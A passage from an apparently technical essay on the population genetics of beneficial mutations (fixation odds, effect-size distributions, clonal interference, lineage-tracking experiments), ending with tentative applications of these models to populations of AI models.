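Often several beneficial variants are possible at once, and each keeps arising until one of them takes over. Gillespie worked out the odds. Suppose that each variant arises μ times per individual per generation in a population of N. Copies of variant j that will survive then appear at a rate of Nμ × 2s_j per generation, and the wait for the first such copy follows an exponential distribution. This second use of the exponential concerns waiting times and has nothing to do with effect sizes. When several events have exponential waits, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. N, μ and the 2 cancel, which leaves

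chance that variant j is next = s_j / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_b),

where b is the number of beneficial variants available.

If three variants have advantages of 6, 3 and 1 per cent, their chances of being the next to succeed are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The fittest variant is always the most likely to be next, but its chance may be small when there are many variants of similar fitness. Gillespie also points out that, less intuitively, the average wait for the first success is the same whichever variant succeeds. With N = 100,000 and each variant arising once per 100 million births, the wait in this example averages 5,000 generations, even when the weakest variant succeeds.

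The rule assumes that beneficial variants all arise equally often, and rarely enough for one to die out or take over before the next successful one appears. McCandlish and Stoltzfus give the general form, which weights each variant by the rate at which it arises multiplied by its chance of fixation. A variant with a modest advantage can therefore be more likely to be the next to take over than one with a large advantage, if it arises often enough.

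Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, combined exponential effects with the rule that a variant's chance of fixation is proportional to its fitness advantage. If the present type ranks i-th in fitness among the types within reach, the next type to take over has an average rank of (i + 2)/4. When nine better types are available, i is 10 and the average rank is 3, halfway between always picking the best (rank 1) and picking at random among the nine (average rank 5). The best of the nine wins 31 per cent of the time and the worst about 1 per cent. In simulations with exponential, gamma and normal fitness distributions, the winner's average rank for i = 10 was between 3.01 and 3.07.

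Orr found that with b beneficial variants available, the next takeover improves fitness by 2m × b/(b + 1) on average. This is close to the doubling among survivors, 2m, when b is large, but it is only m when b = 1, because a single variant that keeps arising will eventually take over whatever the size of its advantage.

*An empirical test of the mutational landscape model of adaptation* (Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues, 2005) reports a direct test with 20 populations of a virus that infects bacteria, all started from the same ancestor. The researchers let each population adapt until its growth had clearly improved, then sequenced its genome to find the first beneficial mutation to take over. Nine different variants took over, with advantages of 11 to 39 per cent. By Orr's calculation, the fittest should have taken over in about six populations, but it did so in one. The two variants that took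 over most often, in six and five populations, both came from a change of the DNA letter C to T. In these viruses, that change happens about eight times as often as the change from G to T that produced the fittest variant.

When Rokyta and colleagues weighted each variant by how often it arises, the observed results became 21 times more probable. Twenty outcomes spread over nine variants cannot test the rule very strictly, though. If the unweighted rule were true, results at least this far from its predictions would still occur about one time in ten. The experiment supports the weighted rule mainly because the weights came from other virus sequences, not from the 20 results.

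### How many new variants it takes

Simulations of adaptation often give a population repeated chances to adapt by introducing new variants one at a time. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, the program draws a waiting time until the next beneficial mutation, determines its advantage and applies Kimura's formula. If the mutation dies out, only the simulated time changes.

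When each new variant has its own independent advantage, P̄ replaces P in the formula for independent copies, and the chance that the first n variants all die out is (1 + 2m)^(−n). At m = 0.03, the chance that at least one of twelve variants establishes is 50.3 per cent. An even chance therefore takes about as many variants as it does with a fixed advantage of 3 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes 52 variants.

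Twelve independent copies of one variant of unknown advantage are not as good as twelve different variants. The copies share a single draw from the distribution, and if the draw is poor, every copy has the same poor chance. For a given s all n copies die out with probability e^(−2ns), and averaging over the exponential distribution gives a chance of success of

2nm/(1 + 2nm).

With n = 12 and m = 0.03, the chance of fixation is 42 per cent. Reaching an even chance takes 17 copies, and reaching 95 per cent takes 317, six times the number needed if the variants were all different.

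When the same variant keeps arising, each loss lowers its expected advantage. After n losses, its possible advantages still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean has dropped from m to m/(1 + 2nm). Twelve losses reduce the expected advantage from 3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, and the thirteenth copy has a 3.4 per cent chance of survival. A new, unrelated variant would still have a 5.66 per cent chance.

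## Whether effect sizes are exponential

The exponential distribution began as an assumption. When Gillespie built his model, nobody knew how the advantages of new beneficial mutations were distributed, so he used extreme value theory, which did not require that knowledge. Biologists have since measured the distribution in several bacteria and viruses, with mixed results.

### The argument from extreme values

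A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, since each letter can change into any of three others. Gillespie considered a large population in which nearly everyone carries the same version of the gene, and in which mutations are so rare that only these neighbours matter. To conclude that the beneficial ones have exponential effects, he needed four premises:

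1. The current version is already among the best, because selection has been improving it for many generations.
2. Only a few of the 3,000 neighbours are fitter.
3. The fitnesses of all these versions are independent draws from a single distribution.
4. That distribution has an ordinary upper tail, which statisticians call Gumbel-type. The normal, gamma and exponential distributions all have one.

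The rest of the distribution can have any shape, because Gumbel-type tails all have nearly the same shape far enough out. For example, if the distribution is normal and the current version is u standard deviations above the mean, the density a further s standard deviations up is proportional to e^(−(u + s)²/2), which equals e^(−u²/2) × e^(−us) × e^(−s²/2). The first factor does not depend on s, and the last stays close to 1 while s is small, so the density is approximately proportional to e^(−us), an exponential with mean 1/u.

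When draws come from an exponential distribution, the amounts by which they exceed any threshold have that same distribution. This property determines the gaps between the top-ranked versions. Suppose that four neighbours beat the current version by exponential amounts with mean C. The lowest of the four amounts averages C/4. The other three exceed it by fresh exponential amounts with mean C, so the next lowest is on average C/3 higher. The next gap averages C/2, and the gap between the best and the second-best averages C. From the top down, the gaps therefore have means C, C/2, C/3 and so on, and each is an independent exponential draw. Orr's theory uses the gaps in this form, and Rokyta and colleagues set them out.

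If the current fitness is 100 and C is 4, the four better versions have average fitnesses of 101, 102.3, 104.3 and 108.3. Their average gain is 4. If the second of these, at 102.3, takes over, only two of the original neighbours are still better, by 2 and 6 on average, so the average gain is again 4. The average gain is C for any number b of better versions. This is because the gap of size C/k lies below exactly k versions, so it adds C/k to the gain of each, or C in total. There are b gaps, so the b gains add up to bC.

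Orr showed in 2003 that the whole distribution stays the same, and not only its mean. Dai (2011), in *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations*, works through the simplest cases. If only one better version exists, its gain x is the top gap, with density (1/C)e^(−x/C). If two exist, a random beneficial mutation is equally likely to be either of them, and the density is

½ × (2/C)e^(−2x/C) + ½ × (2/C)(e^(−x/C) − e^(−2x/C)) = (1/C)e^(−x/C).

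Dai also simulated a gene with 3,000 neighbours whose current version ranked 2nd, 10th, 25th or 100th. The gains had nearly the same distribution in each case.

These gains are absolute differences in fitness, whereas the advantage s is a proportion of current fitness. If fitness rises by half while C stays at 4, the mean effect m drops from 4 to 2.7 per cent. Beneficial mutations also become rarer as the current version moves up the ranking, but the surprising part of Orr's result is that they do not become smaller in absolute terms.

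### Truncated and heavy tails

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because extreme value theory allows two other kinds of tail. A truncated tail stops at a maximum advantage, as it would if some physical limit capped growth. A heavy tail falls off as a power of s, so that enormous advantages are rare but not negligible. Joyce, Rokyta and colleagues (2008), in *A General Extreme Value Theory Model for the Adaptation of DNA Sequences*, cover all three kinds with one formula. The share of new beneficial variants with an advantage above s is

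(1 + κs/τ)^(−1/κ),

where τ sets the scale and κ the shape. As κ approaches zero, this becomes the exponential e^(−s/τ). If κ is negative, the share reaches zero at s = −τ/κ. At κ = −1 the distribution is uniform, with every advantage up to the maximum equally common. If κ is positive the tail is heavy. At κ = 1/2, doubling an already large advantage makes it about four times rarer, whereas in an exponential distribution an advantage of ten times the mean is 148 times rarer than one of five times the mean.

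The mean of this distribution is τ/(1 − κ), and its variance is the squared mean divided by 1 − 2κ. For small effects, the average advantage among survivors is therefore

2m(1 − κ)/(1 − 2κ),

which gives the familiar 2m when κ is zero and 1.33m for a uniform distribution. At κ = 1/2 the variance is infinite and the formula breaks down, because it lets the chance of survival exceed 1. Using 1 − e^(−2s) for that chance avoids the problem. With a mean effect of 3 per cent, it gives these values:

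| Shape κ | Largest possible advantage | Average chance of survival | Average advantage of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (uniform) | 6% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| −1/2 | 9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 0 (exponential) | no limit | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 1/4 | no limit | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 1/2 | no limit | 5.1% | 14% |

The chance of survival hardly changes, as was also the case when the gamma distribution replaced the exponential, but the survivors' average advantage more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom.

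The tail also affects which improvement takes over. With a strongly truncated tail, all the advantages are close to the maximum, so each variant is about equally likely to win. The best variant nearly always wins if the tail is very heavy, because its advantage is much larger than the others. If the current type is the tenth fittest, the next winner has an average rank of 3 under an exponential distribution and 3.7 under a uniform one. Joyce and colleagues judge that Orr's results for a single takeover hold reasonably well for κ between −1/2 and 1/2.

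Orr's result that the average gain stays constant is less robust. If the current type's fitness rises by u, the scale changes from τ to τ + κu, so the remaining improvements keep the same average size only if κ is zero. They get smaller on average if the tail is truncated and larger if it is heavy. John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, found the same pattern when they compared the fitness gains of successive mutations that spread in simulations. They suggest using this pattern to infer the type of tail from how a population adapts.

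### Measurements in bacteria and viruses

The strongest support for an exponential distribution came from *Distribution of fitness effects among beneficial mutations before selection in experimental populations* (Kassen and Bataillon, 2006), which measured the fitness of 665 single-step mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in a range of environments. The effects of the beneficial mutations were indistinguishable from an exponential distribution, although the original strain ranked much higher in some environments than in others. Only some of the 665 mutants count towards this result, because they were all resistant to an antibiotic and resistance reduced the fitness of many of them.

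Beisel, Rokyta and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the Extreme Value Domain of Attraction*, point out that Kassen and Bataillon compared the exponential with the gamma distribution, which also has a Gumbel-type tail. That comparison can suggest whether the mutations come from far enough up the tail, but it cannot detect a truncated or heavy one. Beisel and colleagues instead test κ = 0 against any other value of κ. They also measure each effect from the smallest one observed, not from the original strain, because experiments tend to miss the smallest effects. This loses one data point but leaves κ unchanged. They cannot fix the shortage of data, because if few beneficial mutations exist, repeating the experiment mostly turns up the same ones.

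In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MacLean and Buckling (2009) used this test to examine the premise that the current type is already among the best. They collected 80 independent bacterial clones resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin and found 15 distinct mutations among them. They then measured growth at four doses of the antibiotic. At higher doses, the original strain was less fit and more of the 15 mutations were beneficial.

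| Dose (mg per litre) | Original strain's growth, relative to no drug | Beneficial mutations | P value for an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 9 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 70% | 9 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 38% | 14 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.009 |

A low P value means that exponential effects would seldom produce data this far from an exponential. As Gillespie's argument implies, the exponential matches the data when the strain is fairly fit but not when it is less fit. However, the two rows where the exponential matches also have the fewest mutations, and MacLean and Buckling acknowledge that the test is weakest there.

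They attributed the failure at high doses to how rifampicin binds. It fits tightly into a small pocket of the enzyme it blocks, so most changes to the pocket give strong resistance, and large effects are common. With a more flexible antibiotic that binds in the same place, the departure from an exponential was no longer significant (P = 0.09). This supports the explanation only weakly, because that comparison also had just nine mutations.

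Nine mutations can be enough to reject an exponential tail if the departure from it is large. In *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008) tested the nine mutations that had taken over in the 20 virus populations of their earlier experiment, and rejected an exponential tail with P = 0.006. They also rejected it for a second virus, with P below 0.001, using 16 mutations that let that virus infect a new host. The shape parameter κ, which is 0 for an exponential tail, was about −1 for both viruses. Small effects were no more common than large ones, and there seemed to be an upper limit on effect size.

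Neither data set quite refutes Gillespie. The nine mutations had already outcompeted other variants, so they over-represent large effects, and measuring from the smallest effect does not remove all of that bias. The other 16 avoid this bias because the researchers picked them without regard to their growth rates. However, the original virus could not grow on the new host at all, which violates Gillespie's assumption that the original type is already fit. Rokyta and colleagues reply that the fittest mutants should still lie in the upper tail of the fitness distribution, however fit the original virus is.

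Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, found the opposite departure from an exponential, a heavier tail. The enzyme breaks down several antibiotics well but cefotaxime poorly. The researchers introduced random errors into its gene, grew the bacteria at a low dose of cefotaxime, and identified 48 distinct beneficial mutations. The least beneficial raised the tolerated dose by about 6 per cent and the most beneficial raised it 27-fold. Most estimates of κ were between 0.5 and 1, and the tail remained heavy when they excluded the top mutant.

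When Schenk and colleagues converted resistance into fitness, the distribution of effects had a heavy tail at every dose except the lowest, where they could not distinguish the tail from an exponential. In their model a bacterium leaves at most two descendants per generation, so no advantage can exceed 100 per cent, and the power law cannot continue past that limit. The heavy tail therefore describes only the range of effects they observed.

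Species and drugs differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot easily isolate the effect of being well adapted. The *Escherichia coli* experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 is a cleaner test, because its twelve populations have adapted to the same sugar solution for over 75,000 generations. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) disrupted genes in both the ancestors and their descendants with more than 100,000 different insertions of DNA, and tracked how fast each mutant spread. The share of insertions that gave an advantage above 3 per cent fell from 0.9 per cent in the ancestors to 0.5 per cent after 50,000 generations.

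Couce and colleagues also examined two populations after 2,000 and 15,000 generations, when fitness had risen by about 25 and 50 per cent. The beneficial tail had shrunk and come closer to an exponential, and most of this change happened early. This is the best evidence for Gillespie's first premise, since the same lineages moved toward the predicted shape as they adapted. However, it mainly concerns mutations that break genes, because insertions usually break the genes they land in.

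### An exponential that evolution produces

An exponential distribution can also arise where the extreme-value argument does not apply. *Distribution of fitness effects of mutations* simulated a simple gene network. When the network started at a thousandth of its maximum fitness, 37.9 per cent of mutations were beneficial. Beneficial mutations were therefore neither rare nor extreme, yet an exponential still described their effects best. A good exponential fit in a real population is weak evidence for Gillespie's explanation.

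Barlukova and Rouzine (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect*, give a different one: evolution uses up the large improvements first. In their model, each site in the genome holds either a better or a worse version, and a beneficial mutation can occur only where the worse version remains. Let g(s) be the number of sites at which the better version gives an advantage s. In the simplest case, selection removes the worse version at a rate proportional to s, so after t generations a fraction of about e^(−st) remains. The improvements still available then have the distribution

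g(s) × e^(−st).

The first factor never changes, while the second gets steeper every generation, so the second eventually dominates and the product looks exponential whatever the shape of g. Barlukova and Rouzine show that the steepness also grows in proportion to time when evolution at one site affects evolution at others, as it does in organisms that do not exchange genes. In one of their simulations, 10,000 genomes began with the worse version at a fifth of their 100 sites, and the mean effect was 5 per cent. By generation 50, almost none of the large improvements remained.

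This argument and Gillespie's rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Gillespie draws each neighbour's fitness afresh, so a mutation's effect in one version can't be predicted from its effect in another. Barlukova and Rouzine give each mutation a fixed effect, whatever else the genome contains. Real genomes fall somewhere between the two. In the evolved *E. coli* strains, 3 to 6 per cent of insertions had a significantly different effect than in the ancestor.

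The two accounts also predict different future gains. With fresh draws, the average absolute gain stays constant, but with fixed effects it shrinks as the good mutations run out. The sharp decline of the beneficial tail in the *E. coli* populations fits fixed effects more easily, although improvements become rarer under both accounts.

Calling the exponential "universal" is too strong, given the viruses and the resistance enzyme, but Barlukova and Rouzine's explanation can accommodate these exceptions. A new host or a new drug creates a set of improvements that selection has not yet depleted, and their effects can have any distribution. The explanation also does not apply once a population is so well adapted that harmful mutations restore the worse versions as fast as selection removes them. The frequency of a worse version is then roughly proportional to 1/s, which is not exponential.

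### Changes to software and AI models

None of these measurements concerns AI models, and we can't infer from bacterial experiments how advantages are distributed among changes to a model. Ordinary software is a closer comparison. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Each experiment showed a proposed change to some users and not to others, typically for a week and with about 20 million users in total. After allowing for measurement noise, Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the quality of ideas follows a Student's t distribution with between one and two degrees of freedom. This distribution has infinite variance, and its shape parameter κ is between 1/2 and 1, about the same as for the resistance enzyme.

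If most of the total gain comes from a few exceptional ideas, even a small test will reveal them, so a company should run small tests of many ideas instead of precise tests of a few. This is the main argument of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), the published version.

Bing was already a mature product, and large platforms often look for improvements of a fraction of a per cent. Gillespie's first premise therefore seems to hold, yet the tail is far from exponential. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate includes harmful ideas as well as useful ones, and because engineers had already discarded many proposals before testing. More importantly, the estimate measures quality by user response, whereas fitness is the expected number of successors. A model with slightly higher quality might get nearly all of the copying or none of it, so the distributions of quality and fitness could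 have very different shapes.

Of the four premises, the most plausible for AI models is that the current type is already among the best. It fits a training recipe that a laboratory has long tuned against the same measures much better than it fits a model in a new task. For a new task, the bacterial results at high drug doses are a reason not to assume that effect sizes are exponential.

The assumption that variants are independent draws is harder to defend. Five models trained on versions of the same new data set share most of its effect. In Gillespie's argument, the largest gap is between the best and second-best variants, but these five models would probably have similar fitness. They also amount to fewer than five independent tries at finding an improvement, for the same reason that repeated copies of one variant do.

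Developers also choose which changes to try, and that choice can affect the distribution of effect sizes. The mix of mutations matters even in bacteria. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered *E. coli* strains in which the share of transitions, one of the two chemical classes of single-letter mutation, ranged from 2 to 97 per cent, and found that the distribution of fitness effects depended on that share. A laboratory that moves from adjusting old settings to testing new architectures changes its mix far more drastically.

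Screening before release changes the distribution again. Suppose ideas have exponentially distributed advantages with mean m, and a pilot test passes each with a probability proportional to its advantage. The released variants then have the humped distribution that survivors had before, with mean 2m. Early chance loss filters them a second time, and for small m the eventual survivors average 3m. This is 1.5 times the average among released variants, whereas the ratio would be 2 if the released variants had an exponential distribution.

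Mixing small and large changes has the opposite effect. Suppose 99 per cent of beneficial changes are adjustments with a mean effect of 1 per cent and the other 1 per cent are redesigns with a mean effect of 20 per cent, with effects exponentially distributed within each group. The overall mean is 1.2 per cent. Redesigns make up 13 per cent of survivors, and the survivors' average advantage is 6.1 per cent, about five times the mean among new changes, rather than double as with a single exponential. This mixture has a Gumbel-type tail, because nearly all of the largest effects come from redesigns, whose effects are exponential, but in a sample of a few dozen changes it would be hard to distinguish from a power law.

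A heavy tail also makes the mean effect m hard to estimate from past improvements. The largest 1 per cent of advantages make up 5.6 per cent of the total with an exponential distribution, but 19 per cent with κ = 1/2. A sample of 20 past improvements has an 82 per cent chance of including none of these largest advantages. With κ = 1/2 and a true mean of 3 per cent, samples that missed them would average about 2.5 per cent.

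## Several improved variants competing at once

The estimate that a variant takes over with probability 2s assumes that no better variant arises while it spreads. In a population of 100,000, a variant with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 600 generations to spread, which is ample time for a better one to arise. Suppose that a tenth of the population already carries variant A when variant B, with an advantage of 10 per cent, appears in an individual that lacks A. If B escapes early loss, its carriers outgrow the rest of the population, including carriers of A. Variant A then disappears, even though it was beneficial and had survived the early generations, when chance loss is most likely. Biologists use the term clonal interference for this competition between beneficial variants in separate lineages that cannot combine them.

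Around 1930, R. A. Fisher and the geneticist H. J. Muller recognised competition between beneficial mutations as a disadvantage of reproducing without sex (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009, *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*). Asexual individuals cannot combine beneficial mutations that arose separately, so a lineage can have two such mutations only if the second occurs again among descendants of the first carrier. Early calculations gave every beneficial mutation the same advantage. In 1998 Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski let the advantages vary, so that a later variant could be better than an earlier one.

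### The Gerrish-Lenski calculation

Let λ be the expected number of superior variants that arise and establish while a variant with advantage s is spreading. If such variants arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is e^(−λ). The variant has to survive early loss and then meet no superior rival, so

chance of taking over = P(s) × e^(−λ).

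To find λ, start with the number of births in which a rival could appear. Gerrish and Lenski take the spread to last 2 ln(N)/s generations. Because the rise is symmetrical, on average half the population lacks the variant during that time, which gives N ln(N)/s births among non-carriers. A fraction U of these births produces a new beneficial variant. With exponential effects of mean m, the chance that a new variant is better than s and also establishes is the integral of 2x × (1/m)e^(−x/m) over all x above s, which is 2(s + m)e^(−s/m). Multiplying the three quantities gives

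λ = 2NU ln(N) × (1 + m/s) × e^(−s/m).

Wilke uses this formula in *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* with an extra factor for harmful mutations, which is left out here.

In a population of 1,000 where one birth in 10,000 produces a beneficial variant and s and m are both 0.03, about 230,000 births occur among non-carriers while the variant spreads. These births produce 23 beneficial variants. Between eight and nine of them have an advantage above 3 per cent, and on average 1.02 of those become established. The chance that none does is e^(−1.02), or 36 per cent, so the original variant's chance of taking over falls from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent.

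If beneficial variants arise ten times as often, λ is 10.2 and the chance is about one in 450,000. If the population is ten times larger instead, λ is 13.6, because the spread also takes longer, and the chance is about one in 13 million. With both changes λ is 136. The effect on variants with larger advantages is much milder:

| Advantage s | Early loss only | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
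| 1% | 2.0% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | almost 0 |
| 6% | 11.1% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 31.4% | 31.3% | 30.6% |

In the larger population, a new variant of unknown advantage has roughly a 1 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5.7 per cent without interference. The variants that take over have an average advantage of about four times m, whereas early loss alone would make it twice m.

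Wilke also derived a simple threshold. Interference begins to matter when N ln(N) exceeds 1/(2U), which means that a beneficial variant arises somewhere in the population more than once every 2 ln(N) generations. For N = 1,000, the threshold is once every 14 generations. The example above is just past it, with one beneficial variant arising every ten generations. For N = 100,000, the threshold is once every 23 generations. The threshold does not depend on the mean effect m, because variants with smaller advantages establish less often but take proportionally longer to spread.

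Many microbial populations are far above this threshold. Park and colleagues cite estimates that between one in 10 million and one in 10,000 bacterial births produces a beneficial mutation. Even at the lowest rate, interference begins at a population of about 400,000, and a small flask holds many more bacteria than that.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger from rivals. The time 2 ln(N)/s is too long. With the more accurate estimate for surviving lineages, λ in the first example is about 0.7 and the chance of taking over is 2.9 per cent. The formula also gives a late rival the same chance of establishing as an early one, although a late rival has to compete with a population that is already fitter.

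### Losing to a rival does not stop the takeover

Competition between improved variants affects which one takes over much more than whether any does. In *Modeling Stochastic Clonal Interference*, Campos, Adami and Wilke simulated populations of 1,000 in which two beneficial variants appeared a set number of generations apart, and repeated each case 100,000 times. The chance that at least one variant took over was the same for every interval, and it matched the formula for two independent attempts, P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are each variant's chance of taking over on its own.

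If two variants have advantages of 10 and 50 per cent, the chance that at least one takes over is 66 per cent. On its own, the weaker variant would take over 17.6 per cent of the time. If the stronger one appears first, the weaker one succeeds only when the stronger one dies out, so its chance falls to 7 per cent. A long head start raises the weaker variant's chance of being the final winner only to about 9 per cent, because the stronger variant can still replace it after it has spread to the whole population.

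A variant's rivals also cannot be treated as one average rival. Suppose a variant with a 5 per cent advantage competes with one variant at 1 per cent and another at 9 per cent. Once all three have established, the 9 per cent variant will almost certainly win, but averaging the two rivals' advantages gives 5 per cent, which wrongly suggests an even contest. Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov (2026), in *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities*, extended Kimura's formula from two competing types to any number, a problem open since the 1960s. They found that replacing the rivals with a single average one produces substantial errors.

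### Why the tail of the distribution matters more here

Two distributions of effects with the same mean m give nearly the same average chance of avoiding early loss. They can still differ greatly in how many variants are better than a given one, and the interference that variant faces depends on that number.

In the population of 10,000 above, a variant with a 6 per cent advantage keeps its 11 per cent chance of taking over if effects are uniform between 0 and 6 per cent, because nothing better can arise. If effects are exponential with the same mean of 3 per cent, λ is 3.7 and the chance is 0.3 per cent.

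The type of tail matters even more at larger advantages. With a moderately heavy tail (κ = 1/4) and the same mean, variants that have an advantage above 20 per cent and also establish are about nine times as common as with an exponential. A variant with a 20 per cent advantage would be very unlikely to lose to a better rival under the exponential (λ = 0.03), but would have about a one in five chance of doing so under the heavier tail.

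The tail also determines how much a population gains from more variants. The largest of many exponential draws increases by about 2.3m for each tenfold increase in the number of draws. With a uniform distribution the largest draw soon stops increasing, and with κ = 1/2 it roughly triples. Wilke shows that, with exponential effects, the rate of takeovers in a very large population levels off at m per generation, or one every 33 generations for m = 0.03. Fitness still rises faster in larger populations, but only because the winning variants have larger advantages.

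### When many improvements accumulate together

Gerrish and Lenski assumed that each contender has only one improvement. In a large population, carriers of A may acquire another improvement, C, before B has displaced them, and A and C together may be better than B. Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008), in *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, simulated populations in which this could happen. Variants with small effects still fared badly, but better than the Gerrish-Lenski calculation predicts, presumably because some took over in combination with others. The one-in-millions chances calculated above are therefore too low.

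When enough new variants arise, the population comes to contain many lineages with different numbers of improvements. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher, 2013) describes this as a travelling wave. Most individuals have near-average fitness, a few have much higher fitness, and the whole distribution moves steadily upwards. Most of the later population will descend from those few, so a new variant has a realistic chance of taking over only if it arises in one of them or in an individual almost as fit.

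The physicist Daniel Fisher (2012), in *Asexual Evolution Waves*, gives approximate formulas for the case in which every improvement has the same advantage s. The leaders are ahead of the average by about

q = (L + √(L² − ℓL)) / ℓ

improvements, where L = ln(Ns) and ℓ = ln(s/U). For a population of a million with s = 0.03 and U = 0.0001, q is about 3, so the leaders are some 9 per cent fitter than the average individual. A new 3 per cent improvement in an average individual leaves its carrier about 6 per cent behind them. It will probably multiply for a while and then decline as the average fitness rises past it. In one of the leaders, the same improvement creates a new front-runner.

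About 100 beneficial variants arise per generation in this population, and six of them would establish without interference. Fisher's formula for the wave's speed implies that average fitness rises by only one 3 per cent step about every 75 generations. So roughly one beneficial variant in 7,000 takes over, compared with one in 17 without interference.

The tail of the effect-size distribution determines whether a variant's own effect or its background matters more. If the tail falls off faster than an exponential, large improvements are so rare that variants win by accumulating small ones. If it falls off more slowly, variants usually win through a single large improvement. An exponential is the borderline case, where, according to Neher, success comes mainly from large improvements that arise in fairly good backgrounds.

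A good background can also carry along variants that have no advantage, or even a small disadvantage. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A takeover is therefore weaker evidence that the variant itself was beneficial than if variants spread one at a time.

### Half a million yeast lineages

Until recently, experimenters could see only the variants that became common. In *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015) inserted a barcode, a random sequence of 20 DNA letters, into each yeast cell. Each cell's descendants inherited its barcode, so the team could measure the sizes of about 500,000 lineages at once by sequencing the barcodes. They grew two copies of this population for about 168 generations on limited glucose, diluting each to about 70 million cells every eight generations.

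In the first copy, about 25,000 beneficial mutations with an advantage above 2 per cent had established by generation 112. About 20,000 of them had advantages between 2 and 5 per cent, and these caused most of the early rise in average fitness. After about 70 generations, rarer mutations with advantages around 10 per cent began to outcompete them. By generation 112, about 100 mutations with advantages above 10 per cent were causing the continuing rise. Nearly all of the 25,000 established mutations lost to fitter ones, and by generation 132 the carriers of the smaller improvements were a small fraction of the population.

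Mutations with advantages below 2 per cent rarely got even that far. A variant with advantage s takes about 1/s generations to establish. If the population's average fitness rises by more than s before then, the variant becomes less fit than average.

The two copies behaved almost identically for the first 80 generations, because thousands of small improvements average out. They diverged later, because the outcome then depended on when a few mutations with large effects happened to appear. Ordinary sequencing, which detects only mutations carried by more than about 1 per cent of cells, would have found about 15 of the improved lineages.

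Most effects were between 2 and 5 per cent, with small peaks at 7 to 8 and 10 to 11 per cent, so their distribution was not exponential. These estimates rely on separating real growth from noise in very small lineages. *A Bayesian filtering method for estimating the fitness effects* (Kuo and Kryazhimskiy, 2025) shows that the standard method for this can be biased under some conditions. The barcode counts show directly that large improvements replaced small ones, so that finding is less open to doubt.

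Frenkel, Good and Desai (2014) tested the premise about better rivals more directly in *The Fates of Mutant Lineages and the Distribution of Fitness Effects*. They added yeast with a known advantage to 658 populations, each with an effective size of about 100,000, using enough cells to make early loss unlikely. Strains with a 7 per cent advantage took over every time, while strains with a 5 per cent advantage took over in 84 per cent of populations. In the other 16 per cent, new mutations in the resident yeast produced a fitter rival.

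Frenkel and colleagues inferred that new beneficial mutations arose in one birth in 10,000 and had a mean effect of 0.85 per cent. An exponential distribution of effects matched their data better than a uniform distribution or a single effect size, the only other basic shapes they tried. With these values, the Gerrish-Lenski calculation gives about a 70 per cent chance that a strain with a 5 per cent advantage will take over if it starts at half a per cent of the population. The observed figure was 84 per cent, so the estimate is reasonably close and, as expected, too low.

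In laboratory yeast, less fit lineages regularly overtook fitter ones, even though lineages that gained an early advantage grew larger and so had more chances to acquire the next improvement. Nguyen Ba, Cvijović and colleagues (2019) observed this in *High-resolution lineage tracking reveals travelling wave of adaptation in laboratory yeast* by adding new barcodes as their populations evolved, which let them follow successive improvements within a lineage.

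### Which AI populations would be in this regime

Improved AI models interfere with one another only when improvements arise often relative to rounds of replacement. By Wilke's test, a population of 1,000 models reaches the threshold when a modification that raises a model's expected number of successors arises somewhere in the population once every 14 rounds. Thousands of developers fine-tuning models independently could easily exceed that rate. There is no interference if a single laboratory tests changes one at a time and adopts each success everywhere before trying the next.

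Slow spread has the same effect as a high supply of new variants. If developers modify their models every week but replace them once a year, each round of replacement includes about fifty weeks of modifications, so U is higher. A variant with a small advantage also needs many rounds to spread, and a better rival may appear in any of them. A variant so good that nearly everyone adopts it within two or three rounds is much less likely to meet such a rival.

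The modifications also have to differ from one another. If ten developers independently find the same training recipe, their lineages compete, but the recipe takes over whichever lineage wins. The calculation applies only while improvements stay in separate lineages, and merging can combine them in one lineage.

For a fine-tuned model, the genetic background corresponds to the base model. A 3 per cent improvement to a base model that is 9 per cent behind the leaders will probably disappear with it, unless someone repeats the improvement on a better one. Conversely, a behavioural tendency with no advantage of its own could spread to most models because the base model that developers kept improving happened to have it.

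## What counts as a population among AI models

Nearly every estimate so far depends on N, which biologists get by counting organisms. What to count is less clear for AI models. A company that runs one model on 100,000 machines has 100,000 copies, one set of weights and perhaps one manager who decides when to replace the model. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the Wright-Fisher model to the examples in a training set, so N there is the number of examples.

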